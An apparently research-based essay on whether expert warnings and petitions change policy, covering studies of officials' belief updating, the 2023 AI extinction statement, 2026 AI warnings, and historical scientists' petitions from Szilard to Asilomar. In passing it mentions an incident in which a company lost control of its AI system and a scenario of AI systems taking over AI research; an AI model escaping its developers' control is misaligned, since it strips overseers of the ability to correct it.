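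Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. Attending the session raised the use of reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. This estimate adjusts for invited mayors who did not attend. Across all invited mayors, the rise was only about four points. The standard error of the 10.3-point estimate is 5.3 points, so plausible effects range from about zero to 21 points.

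Beliefs also changed modestly. The session gave 12% as the main estimate of how much reminders increase tax compliance. Officials in the control group missed that figure by seven points on average, and a mayor's attendance reduced the error by about 1.4 points. Tax officials who had not attended also became more accurate, so they must have learned the information from the mayors or their printed summaries.

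The new beliefs did not necessarily cause the new policy. Some mayors may have adopted it just because they learned that reminder letters exist. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Kahan raised the same problem with the gateway belief model.

In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, Hjort and colleagues measured only beliefs. Officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then saw the result of a real study. On average, their estimates moved about a third of the way from their original guess to the study's result, and further when the study was large. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimate.

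Officials may pay too little attention to how uncertain a result is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of two international development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. The policymakers knew less than the researchers about the programmes in question, yet were more certain of their estimates.

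All three groups gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news, and did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. Vivalt and Coville calculated how these habits would affect someone who read six typical studies. Compared with a person who followed Bayes' theorem, the reader would expect an effect about 9% larger and consider a 31% narrower range of effects plausible.

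Uncertainty more clearly affected how people allocated money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a real sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. When the evidence on cash transfers was less precise, people allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. An official who learns that AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary widely might respond similarly, by paying for research before restricting the technology.

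Governments also leave good evidence unused. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of changes to their own communications, such as letters to residents. The cities adopted the tested change after 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. They were most likely to adopt changes to communications they already sent, because these needed no new procedure.

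Legislators also rely heavily on colleagues. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes work by Adam Zelizer, who briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made legislators more likely to co-sponsor those bills, and the effect spread to the colleagues who shared their offices. Christian Fong found that when a legislator joined a new committee, that legislator's usual collaborators began voting with them more often on the committee's subject. So an expert statement could influence a whole legislature by convincing a few members the others trust on AI.

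The 2023 statement differs from everything these researchers tested because it concerns a danger and doesn't name a measure that an official could adopt. A Brazilian mayor could send the reminder letter, but a minister who accepts that AI extinction risk should be a global priority still has to choose among research, licences, a treaty and many other responses, most of them expensive or controversial. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap and not obviously political, so their result is probably close to the largest effect that research can have on officials.

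### What local officials think about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, city and township officials, one with 524 respondents in April–May 2022 and the other with 504 in May–June 2023.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
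| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These are large changes for a single year, but they can't be credited to the 2023 statement. It came out on 30 May, partway through the two months of the second survey, so some officials may have answered before it existed. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival chatbots had also appeared since the first survey. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences, and note that many analysts attribute the surge in AI regulation to ChatGPT.

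Comparing officials who answered just before 30 May with those who answered just after it would remove most of these other causes. But if the 504 officials were split evenly between the two groups, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Officials who answer a survey late may also differ from those who answer promptly.

The survey is more useful for showing that officials with similar beliefs about AI can disagree about regulating it. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar harms and benefits, yet Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. Convincing a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore add less support for a new law than convincing a Democrat would. The 74% figure also refers to support for regulation in general. When Hatz and colleagues asked about particular measures, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules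 and 72% favoured rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. An official could support either measure without believing that AI could cause extinction.

More than half of the officials (52%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so experts may be able to guide them. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found signs that state legislators deferred to experts between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators from both parties cooperated, partly because neither party was yet clearly associated with the issue and partly because they listened to nonpartisan experts, especially academics.

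That cooperation weakened as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better organised, and proposals moved from study groups to binding rules. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are the stronger evidence. If Jacobson and colleagues are right, experts have the most influence while an issue is new, and people who sign later AI statements face legislators who hear from more lobbyists and have clearer party positions to follow.

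### Official uses of the 2023 statement

When a politician mentions a warning, the record can support four increasingly strong conclusions:

1. **Quotation.** The politician repeats the warning, perhaps to support a decision already made.
2. **Agenda-setting.** The warning leads officials to discuss or schedule something that they would otherwise have left alone.
3. **Stated change of mind.** An official says that the warning changed their view.
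4. **Policy that would not otherwise have happened.** A government adopts a measure that it would not have adopted without the warning.

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole statement in her annual address to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*). This was the most prominent quotation of the statement by an official. She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports the state of climate science to governments.

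The statement may have helped to put that panel on the agenda, but von der Leyen did not say so in her speech. She presented the panel as building on earlier work, including the Hiroshima Process, a set of talks on AI that the G7 countries had begun before the statement came out. She also praised the EU's AI Act, which cannot have resulted from the statement because the Commission had proposed it in 2021. Quoting a warning about extinction evidently did not commit her to slowing AI down, since in the same part of the speech she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

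The statement may have had more influence on the agenda in Britain. About a week after its release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. On 26 October, shortly before the summit met at Bletchley Park, he gave a speech about the risks. According to a transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he spoke first of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. He described losing control of AI as a possibility only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", and then quoted the statement. *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (The Independent, 2023) reports that he also announced a national AI safety institute.

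The order of events makes it hard to tell what effect the statement had. In April, the government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the safety institute. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before their names appeared on the statement, and the government mentioned "existential threats" in its account of the meeting. The statement may have made a summit easier to justify or brought it forward, but the government was already funding the work and meeting the signers, so it might well have held one anyway.

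The speech also shows that an official can accept a warning and still reject strict rules. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said Britain would not rush to regulate. He and von der Leyen used the same sentence to support different proposals, both for bodies that would study AI. Neither leader said the statement had changed their mind.

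The US Congress was already paying attention to AI before the statement came out. Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation two weeks earlier. In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed the statement. Their invitations are weak evidence that it influenced even the subcommittee's agenda, because the hearings had begun before the statement and all three were obvious witnesses. Any effect of their testimony would also be hard to attribute to the statement, which was a single sentence, because the witnesses could explain their reasons and answer questions.

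Bill counts are also weak evidence of how legislators respond to expert warnings about extinction. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislatures considered 191 AI bills in 2023 and passed 14. But many of the state laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes in political advertising, profiling and police work, which legislators who feared extinction would have had little reason to address first.

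### The warnings of 2026

Unlike the signers of the 2023 statement, the AI company employees who asked for pacing tools in July 2026 addressed only the U.S. government. In mid-September, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* still described the next steps of both the industry and the government as unclear, so a quick effect on federal policy seems unlikely.

The request may have influenced company leaders first. That September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to "pace" the frontier, meaning to slow the rate at which the best models improve. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. The essay's wording is similar to that of the employees' request, which suggests a link, but Amodei could have reached the same view independently.

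Martin, a former US Treasury official who worked on national security reviews of foreign investment, calls Amodei's essay the most immediate reason the subject reached a wide audience. He also names three longer-term causes: the Hugging Face incident, a report from Anthropic that people had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and the gradual effect of more scientists issuing warnings and more people using AI themselves.

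These causes are hard to separate because they came close together and reinforced one another. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction would probably have seemed less credible without an incident that summer in which a company lost control of its own system. The incident might have interested only security specialists if no one had connected it to a larger danger. Officials had also long worried about people misusing AI. Martin says the attempts to research biological weapons were exactly what he and his colleagues had worried about in government.

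Axios' *First look* describes the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. That would be a notable change of position, but the article gives no reason for it. It would count as a stated change of mind in response to expert warnings only if an official explained it that way. Even that explanation might be incomplete, because a politician may prefer to credit scientists rather than voters' anger about data centers.

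The AI bills before Congress in December 2026 had not passed and so were not yet policy, which means neither the July request nor the September warnings can have reached the fourth grade through Congress. The timing of the bills is also poor evidence that the experts set the agenda, because members of Congress had been introducing many AI bills since 2023, and some would have done so again in the autumn of 2026 whatever the experts said.

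A bill's contents could be a better clue to what prompted it than its date. Rules about containing AI systems and reporting incidents would fit the Hugging Face case, while limits on how fast AI can improve itself would fit the July request and Amodei's essay. The evidence would be much stronger if a sponsor who opposed such limits in June supported them in October and cited the warnings as the reason. Researchers could also repeat Zelizer's approach by briefing a random half of legislators' offices on a warning and comparing how many members of each half co-sponsor the relevant bill.

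Voters and companies give legislators other reasons to support or oppose AI rules. A member of Congress can support them because of electricity prices, jobs or children's safety, but quote an extinction warning because it sounds weightier. Legislators who worry about extinction may still hesitate to slow such a large industry. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, and AI companies' shares fell after the September calls for restraint.

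Companies also have their own reasons to want government involvement. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would accept slowing down if its rivals did too, but none wants to go first. A law that binds all of them would solve this problem, so a sincere executive has reason to lobby for one. When the person giving the warning also runs one of these companies, legislators who respond may be following expert advice, an industry request or both, and the official record will rarely show which.

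### A long scenario as a different route

Experts can also reach officials by describing in detail what might happen. In April 2025, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. According to Axios, US Vice President JD Vance read it, and it prompted much discussion among AI researchers and journalists.

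Vance read the scenario but did not necessarily agree with it, so in one way this is weaker evidence than a quotation. In another way it is more impressive, because reading a long scenario takes time and some interest, while a vice president can learn of a one-sentence statement from a headline and give it no thought. The Brazilian mayors who attended a 45-minute research session had also chosen to spend the time, and they were the ones who could then act on what they heard.

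The 2023 statement's persuasiveness depends on who signed it, while a scenario's depends on whether its story seems plausible. A scenario can show an official which decisions they might have to make, in what order and with how little time, none of which the statement covers. But it also contains many more claims for a sceptic to dispute. If one date turns out to be wrong, an official may dismiss the danger as well.

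A scenario can also lead readers to a conclusion that its authors would reject. Competition between the United States and China drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, and an official could finish it convinced that America must build the most powerful systems first. The group's later essay is harder to read that way because it recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement, with a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably would not listen.

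## Scientists' petitions on nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and climate

Scientists had been signing joint warnings for almost 80 years when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The warning that changed behaviour fastest came from only 11 biologists, who in 1974 asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of genetic experiment. Petitions on nuclear testing and climate change attracted thousands of names, but their effects were slower and much harder to trace. Control over the activity probably mattered more than the number of signers, because the biologists and their funders could stop the experiments themselves, while the other signers had to persuade governments.

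### A petition inside a secret project

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, he wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. He also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons, cities everywhere would face "sudden annihilation".

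Sixty-nine colleagues, from a division director to research assistants, signed the petition with Szilard. An earlier version, which asked for no use of the bomb at all at that stage of the war, had 59 signatures. Szilard rewrote it to broaden support, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*.

Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. The petition's failure is therefore not evidence of whether the signers' arguments or expertise would have persuaded them. The signers also could not appeal to the public, which did not know that the bomb existed.

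Working on the bomb gave these scientists no say over its use. The first test had succeeded the day before the date on the petition, and Szilard acknowledged in the text that the weapons were now in the Army's hands, so the 70 signers could not have withheld them by stopping work. Someone later drew up lists that classified the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online with the signers' job titles, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate against them.

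### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Pugwash conferences

Nuclear weapons became a subject of worldwide public argument after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than planned and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One of the crew died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident broke the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb and set off a new wave of opposition to it.

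The best-known result of that opposition was the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which the philosopher Bertrand Russell released in London on 9 July 1955. He had worked closely on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, and Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Ten of the 11 signers won a Nobel Prize at some point in their lives. The other, Leopold Infeld, was the only signer from a communist country. In a little over a thousand words, the manifesto warned of "universal death" in a nuclear war. It called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and on governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

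The scientists met two years later, in July 1957, when 22 of them from ten countries came to the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the delay to organisational and political difficulties. Russell needed people from both sides of the Cold War, but he feared that any hint of left-wing sympathies would discredit the meeting. He therefore kept it separate from the communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers, even though Joliot-Curie was the federation's president. The organisers later stopped taking Eaton's money because many Americans saw him as pro-Soviet.

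The Pugwash conferences became a regular event, with 175 participants by 1962. Because the discussions were private, Soviet and Western scientists could try out ideas on arms control before their governments took them up. In about 1967 Joseph Rotblat, one of the manifesto's signers and for many years the conferences' secretary general, described them as an unofficial channel for this purpose. Another signer, the American chemist Linus Pauling, said in his Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace* (1963), that the conferences had significantly helped governments to draft and ratify that year's treaty against nuclear testing.

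Pauling was not a neutral judge, and Kraft and colleagues are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced some policies directly. They cite Matthew Evangelista's research on Pugwash's role in preparing the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But its talks were informal and many relevant documents are still classified, so historians find its influence hard to assess.

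The timing also helped. Stalin had died in 1953, and Soviet leaders were more willing to let their scientists meet Western colleagues. Secret government studies had already convinced leaders on both sides that a war with hydrogen bombs would be catastrophic. The same text from equally famous scientists might have had no effect five years earlier. Any influence the manifesto had on arms control probably came mostly through the conferences, which continued long after newspapers had lost interest in the text.

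### Pauling's appeal and the 1963 test ban

Pauling also organised a petition, which he wanted as many scientists as possible to sign. In *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World*, which is about 250 words long, Pauling (1957) asked for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests "now". He argued mainly that fallout from every test damaged people's health and would cause more children to be born with serious defects, and that continued testing would help more governments acquire the bomb.

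More than 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's appeal within two weeks of his drafting it in May 1957. Supporters then sent it abroad. Oregon State University's bound copy, from January 1958, is in the name of Pauling "and 9234 Other Scientists", and Pauling later put the total at 11,021 signers from 49 countries. When he presented it to the United Nations, he told the secretary-general that it represented the feelings of the great majority of the world's scientists. He may have been right, but the signatures couldn't show this because he had counted only scientists who agreed with him.

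President Eisenhower noticed the appeal and complained about "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence", according to the National Library of Medicine. Many signers were chemists or physicists, though the central claim was about genetics. But they also included Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Other opponents attacked Pauling's loyalty. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that communists had exploited the petition, according to *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

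In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign. Governments had other reasons to want the treaty, some of them older than the petition, so it can't be credited to the petition alone.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote Eisenhower telling his advisers in May 1954 that a pause in testing would put the Soviets on the spot. He said everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He made these remarks three years before Pauling's appeal and weeks after the fishing boat accident. The Soviet government had also been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s, and at the end of March 1958 it announced that it was halting its own tests. This put Washington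 under great political pressure.

A smaller group of scientists had a more traceable effect on policy. That summer, government-appointed experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could test a bomb in secret. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report on 21 August, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Burr and Montford think the report made his decision easier. Unlike Pauling's signers, these experts were answering a technical question the governments had asked.

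The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks. Pauling estimated that the 1961 and 1962 tests accounted for three-quarters of the explosive power of all tests up to 1963. More than 11,000 scientists had by then asked governments to stop testing, but had no power to compel them.

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Afterwards both were eager to ease tensions and calm public fears, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. But they could not agree on inspections for a test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three a year on Soviet territory, while President Kennedy had wanted eight to ten and might have accepted five or six. Kennedy also worried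 that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to building its own.

The treaty's terms don't show which of these causes mattered most. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout, which fits a response to public fear. But each side could also detect these tests without inspectors, so the deadlock over inspections would have produced much the same treaty. The three governments signed less than a year after the missile crisis and six years after Pauling's appeal, which suggests that the crisis mattered more. But the United States had first suggested a limited ban in 1959, before the crisis. Fear of fallout may therefore explain why the United States made the offer, and the crisis may explain why Khrushchev finally accepted it.

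Scientists contributed to the fear of fallout. People can't see or feel low doses of radiation, and the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were harming anyone, so the public could learn of the danger only from other experts. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that fallout became unacceptable through a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the science was, how much harm people should tolerate and what governments should do about it. In July 1963 Kennedy told Americans that "the malformation of even one baby" should concern everyone, an argument Pauling had been making for years.

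Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve. Lawrence Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (2023), credits a public movement that included the scientists. He cites mass protests, opinion polls and the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. The history dissertation *Containing science* is much bleaker about the Cold War as a whole. It concludes that the US government questioned scientists' loyalty, promoted experts who favoured nuclear weapons, and consistently defeated scientific dissent.

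These accounts partly concern different outcomes. Most of the world stopped testing in the atmosphere, as the petition's signers wanted, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and the arms race continued. Wittner adds that public pressure to end all testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry. The petition belonged to a movement that probably helped bring about the treaty, but nobody can say how much the petition added to the movement's influence.

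### Eleven biologists ask for a pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put such DNA, with a gene for antibiotic resistance, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Several scientists at a conference that year worried that altered bacteria could escape from laboratories and spread, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk. The academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg, who had already postponed some of his own experiments after a colleague warned him of the danger.

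Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published their conclusions in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, as a letter of about 850 words with 11 signers. They made four recommendations:

1. Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as that found in bacteria.
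2. They should think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.
3. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, should consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from around the world should meet early the next year to discuss the problem.

The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested. All laboratories still observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

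Such a small group got this result more easily partly because the signers were asking for a sacrifice that they would share. Cohen and Boyer had done the experiments that raised the alarm, and according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they decided to sign together although they were not on the original committee. The letter's references list unpublished recombinant DNA results by three of its signers. A rival who suspected the signers of trying to hold competitors back could see that they were also delaying their own work.

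The request was also precise enough that biologists could tell from the two descriptions whether an experiment planned by them or a colleague was included. The pause had a likely end, since the proposed meeting was only months away. The field was small enough for word to spread in person. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Daniel Nathans, one of the signers, outlined the recommendations to researchers in Belgium in May 1974, two months before publication. After David Baltimore did the same at a meeting in New York, 12 researchers from Western Europe and Israel wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization asking it to act.

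Finally, the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold support from anyone who ignored its rules. It had no rules for this work in 1974, so the pause itself depended on professional duty and the good opinion of colleagues. But researchers who expected to apply to the NIH again had a practical reason not to defy a committee of the national academy.

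The signers' other requests show how much control over a decision mattered. In December 1974, the National Institutes of Health (1974) replied to Berg that it had been easy to respond quickly to his request for support for the international meeting, because this was "solely within the control of NIH". The advisory committee had taken longer because the agency had to follow a federal law on advisory committees. The same 11 people had made both requests in the same letter, so their fame and number can't explain the difference in speed.

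About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended the international meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. According to the participants' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), a particular concern was whether the pause should end. Most agreed that research should resume under strict safety rules. An NIH committee used their recommendations to write guidelines, which the agency issued in the summer of 1976.

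The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a level of precaution. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers (P4). Many experiments also required weakened bacteria. The middle of three biological levels required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Federal and state legislators proposed laws on the subject during the 1970s, but none passed. Within a few years, researchers concluded from experience that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could amend the guidelines accordingly.

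### Cambridge and the companies

The scientists' control had limits, as residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon found. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the middle of the city. In February 1976 the university used a newspaper's classified section to announce a public meeting about the building work, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds. In June a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover, and the article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with Harvard.

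At public hearings, Vellucci asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The biologists at Asilomar had discussed how to make research safe but had not suggested giving a laboratory's neighbours any part in the decision. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent activities that might harm public health, and the Cambridge council used these powers to stop all recombinant DNA work in the city for three months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board accepted the research but recommended stricter rules than the NIH guidelines.

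A second body with power over the laboratories also acted within weeks, this time against the wishes of many of the experts. It probably would not have considered the matter without the publicity created by the warning from Berg and his co-signers, who had started a public argument that they could not keep within their profession.

A more serious gap in the NIH's power was that its guidelines did not bind private companies, which did not depend on its grants. Commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA. In Greater Boston, local governments filled the gap with their own rules, and about 90 communities there had them by 2024. When a Biogen technician poured five gallons of altered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge in 1982, the company's president had to answer to city officials and was soon taking water samples from the sewers.

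Scheffler argues that these rules helped the industry because a company that met a city's published requirements could invest in a factory with less fear that a sudden public outcry would close it. Some firms came to prefer Cambridge to towns without rules. The 1974 pause came before the industry existed. Eleven scientists probably could not have stopped the same experiments in 1984, when investors were waiting for products.

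### Climate warnings and the Oregon petition

In November 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, released *World Scientists' Warning To Humanity*, an appeal with about 1,700 signers, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences. It covers climate change, the loss of forests and species, damage to soils and oceans, and population growth. The signers acknowledged that predictions of global warming were "still uncertain", with effects that could range from tolerable to very severe, but argued that uncertainty did not justify delay. They asked humanity, in more than a thousand words, to control environmental damage, manage resources better, stabilise population, end poverty and secure equality for women.

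No government could carry out such a list alone, and readers could not easily tell whether anyone had complied. The warning is also unlikely to have caused the main climate agreement of its time, the UN climate convention, which governments had opened for signature five months earlier, in June 1992.

In 2017 the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published a short "second notice" in the journal *BioScience*, with graphs of what had changed since the 1992 warning. More than 15,000 scientists from 184 countries signed it, about nine times as many as had signed the first. They reported that nearly every problem in the first warning had got worse, and that carbon dioxide emissions had risen by more than half. The one clear success was the recovery of the ozone layer, but the treaty behind it dates from 1987, before the first warning, and limited named chemicals made by a small number of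 companies. The 1992 warning did not bring about what its signers wanted, though it may have had some effect, since emissions could have risen even faster without it.

The Oregon petition has about twice as many names as the 2017 notice and supports the opposite conclusion. Its organisers began collecting signatures in 1998. In a text of about a hundred words, the signatories ask the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of scientists agree with the petition or what climate specialists think.

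For their warnings, Ripple and colleagues also collected names without measuring what share of scientists agreed, and many of the signers were not climate specialists. The better reason to believe the warnings over the petition is separate research showing that about 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming.

The experiment that tested the petition against the 97% message found that it can still mislead people about what scientists think. Its effect on policy is much less clear. The organisers asked the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, and it never ratified it. But the Senate had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits, as the protocol later did. The organisers started collecting names only after that vote, so they can hardly take credit for the senators' position.

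### Control and the number of names

| Text | Breadth | Specificity | Signers' control over the activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | 70 scientists in one project | High: no atomic attack unless Japan had refused published terms | None, because the Army already had the bombs | Truman did not see it before Hiroshima |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 11 eminent scientists | Low for governments, higher for scientists | Over holding a conference, but not over weapons | Pugwash conferences from 1957 |
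| Pauling's appeal, 1957–58 | 9,235 scientists, later 11,021 | High: stop all nuclear tests | None | Partial test ban in 1963, with several other causes |
| Berg letter, 1974 | 11 biologists | High: put off two types of experiment | Strong, with a funder able to enforce later rules | Immediate pause, then guidelines in 1976 |
| World Scientists' Warnings, 1992 and 2017 | About 1,700, then more than 15,000 | Low: many changes across society | Almost none | No clear effect on policy |
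| Oregon petition, from 1998 | More than 31,000 graduates | High: reject the Kyoto Protocol | None | US never ratified, but the Senate had already objected |

Petitions with more signers did not have better outcomes. The two texts with only 11 signers each led directly to something their signers had requested, while no result can be confidently credited to the three longest lists. Making a specific request is not enough either, since Szilard and Pauling both did so.

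Like the Berg letter, the manifesto made requests of different groups, so their responses can be compared. Scientists held the conference it called for, which they could do on their own, but governments did not renounce war. A conference is far easier to arrange than world peace, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of control from the effect of ease. In practice the two tend to go together, because people find it easiest to do things that need nobody else's permission.

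Asking one's own profession to stop is also not enough when someone else pays for the work and wants it to continue. In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during World War II, called on scientists in every country to stop working on new nuclear weapons. Other Manhattan Project veterans and the Pugwash council endorsed the appeal. Like the Berg letter, it was addressed to colleagues, but governments owned the weapons laboratories and could replace any scientists who left.

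These cases can't show how often petitions succeed. People remember them because the signers were famous, the subject was momentous or something happened afterwards, and nobody keeps a list of the forgotten ones. In the only clear success, the signers controlled the activity they wanted to stop, and their request was precise, temporary, fairly easy to meet and addressed to a small field. Any of those features might have been enough to change the result. The cases are better evidence that a mechanism is possible than of how strong it is. They show that a petition can stop an activity quickly if a few of the right people sign it, and that having many more signers doesn't guarantee this.

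The comparison suggests that, for AI, the first thing to consider is who could carry out a request, and only then who signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic control some of the most advanced AI development, much as Cohen and Boyer controlled their own experiments. But the 2023 statement they signed contained no request that they stop or change anything. Signers of the March 2023 open letter did request something specific, a six-month pause in training the largest models. However, most of them did not run the companies that would have had to pause, and those companies carried on.

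Even a precise promise from AI company leaders would lack some of the conditions that made the 1974 pause hold. Biologists could wait a few months because no one was yet selling products made with recombinant DNA, whereas AI companies that pause risk losing customers and investors to a rival that keeps going. AI companies also have no common funder like the NIH that could stop funding a company that broke its promise. Governments could take over that role by letting companies train or sell the largest models only if they follow safety rules, as Cambridge did for laboratories without federal grants.

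## Whether a shorter statement gains signers and loses force

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, but few people at those companies had signed the letter calling for a pause two months earlier. The record partly supports the idea that organisers must choose between a short, mild text that many people will sign and a longer, more demanding one that gives readers more to think about. But a text's demands seem to matter more than its length, and there is little direct evidence of how wording affects readers.

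### Four texts and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is about 600 words long. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also listed seven kinds of regulation and public spending, including audits, watermarks and liability for harm.

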